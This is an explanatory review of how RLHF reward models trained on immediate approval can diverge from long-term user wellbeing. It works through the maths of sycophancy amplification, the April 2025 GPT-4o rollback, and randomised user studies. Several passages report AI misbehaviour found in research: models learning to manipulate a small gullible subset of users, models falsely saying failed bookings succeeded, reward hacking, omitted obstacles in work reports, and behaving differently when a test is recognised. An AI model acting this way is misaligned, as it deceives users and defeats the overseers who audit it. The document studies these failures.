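# Immediate engagement and long-term user wellbeing in learned reward models

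## How a reward model is learned and what its score can measure

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs, giving higher scores to those that people are more likely to prefer. Developers fit it to recorded human or AI judgements, then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models into the chat assistants that people now use for homework, code and personal advice. Most of the judgements concern a single reply that the judge has just read, but a reply that pleases its reader immediately can still serve them badly over the following year.

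A woman tells a chat assistant that she plans to leave her job and sell a monthly box of craft supplies. She says that each box will bring in $6 after costs, that she expects to spend $40 on advertising for each subscriber she wins, and that subscribers to such boxes tend to leave after four months. She asks the assistant to tell her that the plan is sound. The assistant could praise her courage and call the idea a winner. It could instead calculate that she would earn $24 from each subscriber over four months and so lose $16 after advertising, and suggest selling to thirty people before she resigns. Whether training reinforces the pleasing reply or the helpful one depends on who compares them, when, and what that person knows.

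### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained. Lambert calls this method the foundation of modern practice in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each comparison yields a preference label, a record that the judge placed one reply above another. Labels now come from other sources too, including ChatGPT users. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert shows two replies presented to users side by side, and buttons for voting a reply up or down. In practice, almost everyone reduces the data to pairs, with one reply chosen and one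 rejected.

A label gives an order and no quantity. To get numbers out of it, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of reply A, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the praise scores 1.2 and the arithmetic 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 judges in 100 would pick the praise. Fitting penalises each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. If the next judge picks the praise, the penalty is 0.37. If the judge picks the arithmetic, the penalty is 1.17, and the fitting procedure pushes the two scores closer together. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where the predictions match the judges' choices as closely as possible.

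Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself and doesn't represent 1.2 units of benefit to anyone. The score also combines everything that influenced the judges, including accuracy, tone, length, layout and flattery. The woman's savings affect it only if a judge considered them, and the judge was usually someone other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts and could mistake what the user wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

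Next, the policy writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy near its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for the optimal policy under this penalty. Each reply's probability under the starting model is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02, so a score difference of 0.8 would raise the probability of the praise relative to the arithmetic by a factor of e^40, or more than 10^17. Real training stops far short of that optimum but moves the policy toward it. With enough optimization, a 69 to 31 split among judges produces a policy that almost always praises.

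Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The change in a reply's probability relative to the starting model serves as the score. The method relies on the same labels and Bradley–Terry assumption, so its score also omits whatever the labels leave out.

For mathematics and code, developers have largely switched to rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passed test. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that preference models remain valuable where nobody can verify quality or describe it in full, as in counselling. The quality of advice about leaving a job is also hard to verify or describe. Outsiders can't easily tell how much any leading assistant's training relies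 on users' ratings, since the companies have not published their full training methods.

### The discount factor, and why it does not reach next month

Reinforcement learning has a standard device for weighing the present against the future. An agent acts at a series of steps and receives a reward at each, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The algorithm tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for a thousandth of its face value. With γ at 0.99 it counts for 90%. A γ close to 1 therefore looks like a recipe for patience, and in a game of chess or a robot's walk it is one.

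In ordinary RLHF, the discount factor γ does not control how much a user's later outcomes count. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one reply make up the whole episode, and implementers usually set γ to 1. The sum of rewards then has a single term, r₀, so γ has nothing to multiply. Ouyang and colleagues used this setup, in which the policy receives a prompt, writes a reply and receives a score, and the episode ends. (The γ in their training objective is a weight on ordinary text prediction.) Some implementations treat each word fragment of the reply as a step, and there γ spans the length of the reply. The woman's bank balance a month later is still not in the sum, because γ can only weigh rewards that somebody has recorded.

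Developers can extend the episode to cover a whole conversation, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) does for customer-facing assistants. The reward stays at zero until an outcome, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint, ends the episode. This is a better way to judge a sales call or a support ticket, but it still leaves out anything that happens after the customer leaves.

A judge can try to mark down a reply that seems likely to cost the user money, and the score would then include a forecast. Ouyang and colleagues tried something close to this early in their project, when they asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. A user who rates a reply herself knows more about her circumstances, but she is prone to present bias, the tendency to give more weight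 to what happens now than to what happens later.

Even a careful forecaster would miss some harms, because no single reply causes them. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant answers that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is defensible, but over several weeks they can delay an honest look at the situation. A judge who sees one turn at a time has no reason to object.

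### Four quantities that a score might track

Engagement is how much people use a system, which a company can measure from its logs as session length, messages sent or return visits. Immediate approval is how much a user likes a reply when it arrives, as shown by a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. A considered preference is what the user would choose after thinking calmly and knowing the relevant facts. Long-term wellbeing is how well the person's life goes over weeks to years.

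The woman with the craft boxes might give the praise a thumbs-up and send twenty excited messages after it. If asked later, in a calm moment, what sort of adviser she wants, she might well describe one who checks her sums. Economists have long known about this kind of split. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount that Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want cigarettes and wish she didn't, but a log of her purchases shows only the first preference. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also point out that reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, while human preferences change with experience.

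Measuring engagement over a longer period does not make it a measure of wellbeing. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, estimates what it calls long-term user value from near-term behaviour. Saves, deeper browsing and return visits raise the estimate, and glances at an image that last less than a second lower it. The title accurately calls this engagement, since a visit next month is still use of the product. At Netflix, *GenRec* (2026) separates members' long-term satisfaction from short-term engagement but relies on proxies for it, because direct long-term measures are noisy and slow to arrive. These proxies estimate how strongly a short-term event is associated with long-term outcomes.

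Engagement and wellbeing often do rise together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studies Ash, a chatbot for mental health support made by Slingshot AI, where most of its authors work. The paper cites evidence that Ash users who engage more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. This makes sense, since somebody who never comes back gets little help. But the evidence is an association, and people who are recovering may find it easier to keep up a routine. Slingshot also has an obvious interest in return visits.

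In the same work, Zhu and colleagues replayed the openings of real conversations with simulated users and selected the assistant's replies by various criteria. Selecting only for replies that users would agree with produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that the full mix of signals achieved. But policies tuned to please in this way also led the simulated users to write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues attributed the fall in distress to users disclosing less, and found no improvement in welfare behind it. Someone tracking return rates and distress markers would have seen an apparent improvement in both. Because the users were simulated and the return visits predicted, the size of the effect for real users is unknown. The mechanism is still plausible, since a person who hears only agreement has less reason to explain what is wrong.

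### What wellbeing consists in

Even with perfect records of how people's lives went, someone would have to decide which lives went well. On one account, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of suffering. On another, it goes well when people get what they want, usually counting only the wants they would still have if they were well informed. On an older account, from Aristotle, it goes well when people flourish, which means acting well and developing their abilities over a lifetime, whether or not it feels pleasant at the time.

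These accounts can rank the same reply differently. Suppose the woman will never act on the craft-box plan and only wants to spend an evening imagining it. Praise does her no harm and makes the evening nicer, so it is the better reply on the pleasure account. If she also wants honest opinions from those she consults, praise goes against that wish even if she never finds out, which counts against it on an account based on satisfied preferences. The arithmetic is probably the better reply on the flourishing account too, since it leaves her better able to judge her own ideas.

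If she is going to resign on Monday and put her savings into the business, then, barring luck, seeing the arithmetic is better for her on every account of wellbeing. Much of the conflict between pleasing people and helping them is like this second case, and researchers can study it without settling which account is right. Anderson and colleagues take roughly this approach. They use "wellbeing" broadly to mean a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes, without committing to a single doctrine.

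What one should measure still depends on which account of wellbeing is right. If wellbeing is the satisfaction of informed wants, considered preference comes close to being wellbeing itself, and a good enough interview could find it. If wellbeing is pleasure or flourishing, a person can reflect carefully and still want something bad for her. Questionnaires reflect the same disagreement. The Satisfaction with Life Scale records people's own judgments of their lives, the PERMA Profiler measures several components of flourishing, and the PHQ-9 records symptoms. A change in an assistant could change scores on one without affecting the other two.

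### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect using one fixed reward model in place of human judges and a second model trained on its labels. Pushing up the learned score too far can lower the score it was meant to predict.

Baldo and colleagues saw the pattern in counselling, even though their reward model learned from the annotations of clinical psychologists. The policy's reward score kept rising during training, but its result on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of the run. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay". In a parallel experiment on fiction, nearly every story contained the word "galactic",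 whatever the prompt. Such damage may not show up in a developer's own metrics. According to Lambert in *Lecture 9*, the training run behind the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

No judge wanted every story set in space, so the reward model was wrong about what judges like. Engineering can reduce errors of this kind. When Baldo and colleagues had a second language model detect such habits during training and penalise them, the score on the counselling benchmark ended at 3.84. The craft-box case is harder to fix, because even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up correctly would score the praise above the arithmetic if users prefer to hear it. Training on more thumbs-up data would make a reward model's predictions more accurate without solving this problem.

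## What training on immediate approval does to a model

Training on immediate approval can turn a slight preference among judges into something the policy does almost every time. The usual result is sycophancy, which means agreeing or giving praise to please the user when the evidence does not justify it. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that judges tended to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already studied what happens when a model is trained hard to maximize a flawed score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) connects these two lines of work mathematically by tracing the bias from the labels to the finished policy.

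### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user writes that he thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but isn't sure. Before reinforcement learning, the model agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects him in the rest. When judges compare the two kinds of reply, 55% pick the one that agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model matches that split by scoring agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

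The penalty β determines how far this gap moves the policy. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies score 0.2 less, the optimal policy under the penalty satisfies

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(0.2/β)

Agreement starts at 30%. With β at 1, a strong penalty, it rises only to 34%. Lower values of β raise it further, to 76% at 0.1 and 96% at 0.05. At 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the formula gives more than 99.9%.

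Developers can also leave the model unchanged, sample several replies to each prompt and show the user the one with the highest score. In this example, a reply that agrees with the user scores highest whenever the batch contains one. The model agrees in 30% of single replies, so the user sees an agreeing reply 76% of the time with the best of four and more than 99% of the time with the best of sixteen.

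Both methods work on replies that the starting model already sometimes produces. If it had agreed with the user about the Great Wall in 1% of replies, training with β at 0.1 would have raised that to 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident of the answer regardless of what the user thinks. Amplification should matter more when the model is unsure, as it might be about whether a user's business plan is good.

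Replies to the same prompt get a range of scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average of e^(r/β) than correcting ones. When the penalty β is strong, this depends on which group has the higher average score. When it is weak, the highest scores dominate the average of the exponential, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can pull the policy toward agreement even if the typical agreeing reply scores poorly.

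Judges can favour agreement in most comparisons without creating a reward for it. Suppose they prefer it by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, and reject it by 95 to 5 in the tenth because the agreeing reply is dangerous. In log-odds, each narrow preference adds about 0.2, or 1.8 altogether, while the one strong rejection subtracts 2.9, so the average gap favours correction. But a bias toward agreement can survive in data that look balanced. If judges reward agreement both with users who think taxes are too high and with users who think they are too low, the reward model learns that agreement is good, even if each camp supplies the same number of prompts.

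Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might favour agreement with the user because it seems kinder, even when they know the reply is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Judges are most likely to share the mistake when they are rating replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on other people's ratings. Developers often check labels by seeing whether judges agree with one another, but this cannot reveal a bias that the judges share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions, which can push many raters' labels in the same direction, and it applies equally to a shared preference for replies that agree with the user.

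Shapira and colleagues tested how often existing reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had an ordinary model write N replies to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. Increasing N made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest. The leading companies' own reward models could favour agreement more or less often than these public ones.

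One fix is to subtract reward when a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, but they have not tried it in training. Applying the penalty requires knowing that the user's belief is false, and a detector that recognises endorsement even when a reply conveys it through selective framing. During training, the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

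### Adding users' ratings to the score

Companies usually train on several signals at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its signals take into account, and explains that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. A simplified version with two signals is

score = primary + λ × thumbs-up

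where "primary" is the developer's main reward, "thumbs-up" is a prediction of how well users will rate the reply, and λ is the weight on that prediction. Return to the woman who wants to hear that her craft-box plan is sound. Suppose the flattering reply gets 0.4 on the primary signal and 0.9 on thumbs-up, and the honest reply gets 0.7 and 0.5.

| λ | Flattering reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
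| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once λ exceeds 0.75, because the honest reply leads by 0.3 on the primary signal and trails by 0.4 on thumbs-up (0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75). So the flattering reply can score higher even when users' ratings have less weight than the primary signal.

The scores change smoothly as λ rises, but the policy can change abruptly. With β at 0.02, optimal training multiplies the odds of the honest reply over the flattering one by about 150 when λ is 0.5 and divides them by about 150 when λ is 1, even though the two replies' scores differ by only 0.1 in both cases.

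The threshold differs from prompt to prompt. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet will often discover a wrong answer within minutes, so flattery gains little extra approval. A user who asks about a quarrel with her sister may not find out for months whether the advice was good. As a developer raises λ, personal advice is therefore likely to become flattering while spreadsheet formulas are still correct, and a developer who mostly tests spreadsheets and code could miss the change.

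Weakening the primary signal has the same effect as raising λ, the weight on thumbs-up. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1, λ is 0.4, and the honest reply leads the flattering one by 0.14. Raising λ to 0.6 reduces that lead to 0.06, and lowering the primary weight to 0.7 instead reduces it to 0.05. If the developer makes both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.03, a problem the team would miss if it tested each change separately.

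### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first explanation, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment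 was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Neither account gives the weights or describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown. OpenAI had reason to want the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its explanation also fits well with the arithmetic of combining scores.

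The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before its release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harms by malicious users. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. But a model trained to win thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, so the A/B tests could add little independent evidence about whether the training had gone wrong.

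Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, came closest to catching the problem. Some reported that it felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, which it later described as the wrong decision.

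By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. Its first explanation had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback and to let users choose among several personalities. Satisfaction over several months is a better target than approval of one reply, but people can stay satisfied for months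 with an adviser who flatters them, particularly if they never learn what better advice would have been.

### Users who reward manipulation

OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days partly because the flattery was easy to see. A model that behaved badly only toward a small group of users would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that training on ratings can produce such a model.

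Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that was already safety-trained, and used language models to play the users and supply their ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, decisions about harmful habits, and politics. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones. In the first experiments, all of the users gave ratings that the model could raise by harmful means. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When a booking failed, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error and gave worse ratings when told about it.

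For the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made the group of simulated users more realistic. Most now gave good ratings only to responsible advice. As few as 2% still rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and background notes implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and give appropriate advice to everyone else, even when the notes contained other cues in place of gullibility.

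A policy that gives each group the replies it rewards will collect more thumbs-ups than one that treats everybody alike. Training therefore favors the first policy, even without an instruction to treat the groups differently, as long as the model can find some cue that separates them. Someone who then read 100 of the model's conversations at random would find about two bad ones, and average satisfaction would look excellent.

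Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety benchmarks, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original, and showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable.

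The main weakness of this work is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues judged that experiments with people would be very costly and possibly unethical, and they call their setup for advice about harmful habits unrealistic. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters and was far less capable than the assistants of 2026. They cite evidence from real people in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' feedback led models to persuade people that incorrect answers were correct. They expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because a model normally has no information about its annotator. A chatbot with access to months of someone's conversations could have plenty of information about what pleases that person.

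Training a model to maximise ratings over a whole conversation may not solve the problem, because the model can influence the user early on to get better ratings later. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as such training improves. When they tried it over up to ten steps, the training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

### Comfort that does not reduce loneliness

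Harm can also build up even when the model never lies and every reply brings some comfort. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a person whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort adds to accumulated harm. They compared agents trained to maximise engagement with agents trained to maximise long-term wellbeing. The engagement agents learned to give immediate relief but did not reduce the underlying loneliness.

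A simpler case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that an evening of comfort lowers a person's loneliness by 3 points that night and raises it by 0.1 on every later night. Comfort looks like the better choice each evening because it helps straight away. After thirty evenings, the person's usual loneliness has risen by 3 points, so comfort now only brings it back to its level before any comfort. The person also has more reason to open the app, so engagement may well be rising.

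Adorno and colleagues built the accumulating harm into their simulation, so it gives no evidence that comfort from a chatbot makes real people lonelier. It shows that if comfort does cause this delayed harm, an agent that maximises engagement has no incentive to avoid it.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that sycophancy in its Claude models has fallen a good deal since 2025. In an automated audit that runs models through simulated scenarios, the Claude 4.5 models of late 2025 scored 70–85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

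The same card records a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measures only unjustified agreement could accidentally encourage such replies. If the woman's craft-box figures had been sound, a wet-blanket reply might have discouraged her from pursuing a good business.

For more recent models, the headline results cover much more than sycophancy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best overall audit scores of any model up to September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports slightly worse overall behaviour than Opus 5 and less honesty under pressure than other recent Claude models. The model more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew were false, when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless.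 A model could defer in this way to the business or developer who writes the system prompt without flattering its users.

OpenAI's recent results are even harder to turn into a sycophancy rate. The chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have no section headed "sycophancy", but they include mental health conversations with simulated users and tests of whether the model deceives people, which may detect some sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to run sycophancy tests before launches, which it could do without publishing a figure. For the later GPT-6.2 models, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions make a report more pleasant to read, but they are at most related to sycophancy.

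A low score in an audit is also less reassuring if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, in which such recognition shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the models' behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. If behaviour improved, real users may be getting more flattery than the audits measured.

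## What is known about the effects on users

An audit can count how often a model flatters people, but only research on users can show how the flattery affects them. To show that immediate approval and long-term wellbeing diverge, researchers have to assign people to different chatbots at random, record how much they like the replies, and measure how the same people are doing later. Random assignment is needed to rule out the possibility that unhappy people chose the more flattering chatbot. Both measurements are needed to tell whether a reward model fitted to approval would have missed the harm.

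Two trials come close to measuring both immediate engagement and long-term wellbeing. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured wellbeing straight after a conversation and again two to three weeks later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings after each of 12 conversations and asked the same people about their social lives over three weeks. Most other studies measure only one of the two, or compare people who chose how much to use a chatbot.

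In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) divide the possible harms into four areas: cognitive capacity, social health, affective wellbeing, and identity and agency. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences that neglects later consequences. In each area, they compare users' immediate gains with the possible losses from repeated use. For example, someone who brings every quarrel to a chatbot gets immediate sympathy but may become worse at settling quarrels.

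Denton and colleagues reviewed existing research and collected no new data. They acknowledge that training is not the only cause of these risks. Their list of longitudinal risks includes a distorted sense of responsibility in conflicts, but each experiment they cite for it took place in a single sitting.

### Advice about conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported those experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared responses from 11 models, including GPT-4o, with those from human advisers. The models' responses endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models' responses still supported the poster 51% of the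 time.

In one experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

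In two experiments, another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The sycophantic reply reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in one and 21% in the other. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A warmer tone did not change the effect on people's judgments, and neither did telling them that a human had written the reply.

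A developer who trained on these ratings would have favoured the replies that made people less willing to apologise. But Cheng and colleagues took all their measurements in one sitting and did not follow up to see who apologised or what happened to the friendships. Some participants in the live chats may have owed nobody an apology. The comparison chatbot also criticised people, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. The study had no neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

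### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral chatbot by using a second model call to remove affirming language from GPT-4o's replies. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to this chatbot, a sycophantic one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics that invited doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

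After the conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than those who had used the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice.

Outcomes outside the conversations were much less favourable. The table gives them as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

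| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |
| Inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family | +0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Average social satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The effect is small for one user, but it could matter across hundreds of millions.

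This is the most direct evidence of divergence so far, because the version that people rated higher left them less satisfied with their social lives. But the evidence is fragile, since Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and three of their four primary outcomes showed no significant effect. The difference of 0.20 is between two chatbots, so it does not establish that the sycophantic one was worse than having no chatbot. The two groups' emotional wellbeing also did not differ, so if wellbeing means feeling good, the sycophantic group had no measurable loss.

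Ibrahim and colleagues think that the chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. But the gap was not randomly assigned, and people who were growing unhappy with their friends for another reason would also report that a chatbot understood them almost as well as other people did.

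A shorter experiment in the same work supports this explanation. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people predicted how discussing it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

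A chatbot that always takes the user's side might also make friends and relatives look worse. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people felt more in the right, since people can excuse their own behavior without blaming the other person more.

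Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose which chatbot to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. Those who chose it tended to say they did so because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Help that replaces asking someone

A chatbot could also affect its users' social lives by giving accurate, impartial help, because someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT has no reason to ring a relative for it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of everyday use by paying 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned participants to stop for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. About 84% of participants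 used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16. People in the 14-day group also met others in person more often and reported more social support. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of them described turning to friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, and about 42% reported little or no change. Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups.

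The payments make this result less certain. People in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying away from AI, and those in the one-day group less than $6. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make the 14-day group look better by comparison. For the extra dropouts to explain the whole difference of 0.10, though, their loneliness would have had to fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation more than that of the people who stayed. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for dropout. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from AI to do them good.

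Zhao and colleagues did not ask people to rate individual replies, so their trial measures the overall effect of using AI assistants and can't show which replies caused the loneliness. If people became lonelier because assistants replaced contact with other people, reducing sycophancy would not be enough to prevent it. A rater would have good reason to approve of an accurate recipe, and could not tell from the reply that the user would otherwise have phoned someone for it.

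### Feeling better, then and later

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers combined several questionnaires into one wellbeing score, which they measured before the conversation, immediately after it and at the follow-up.

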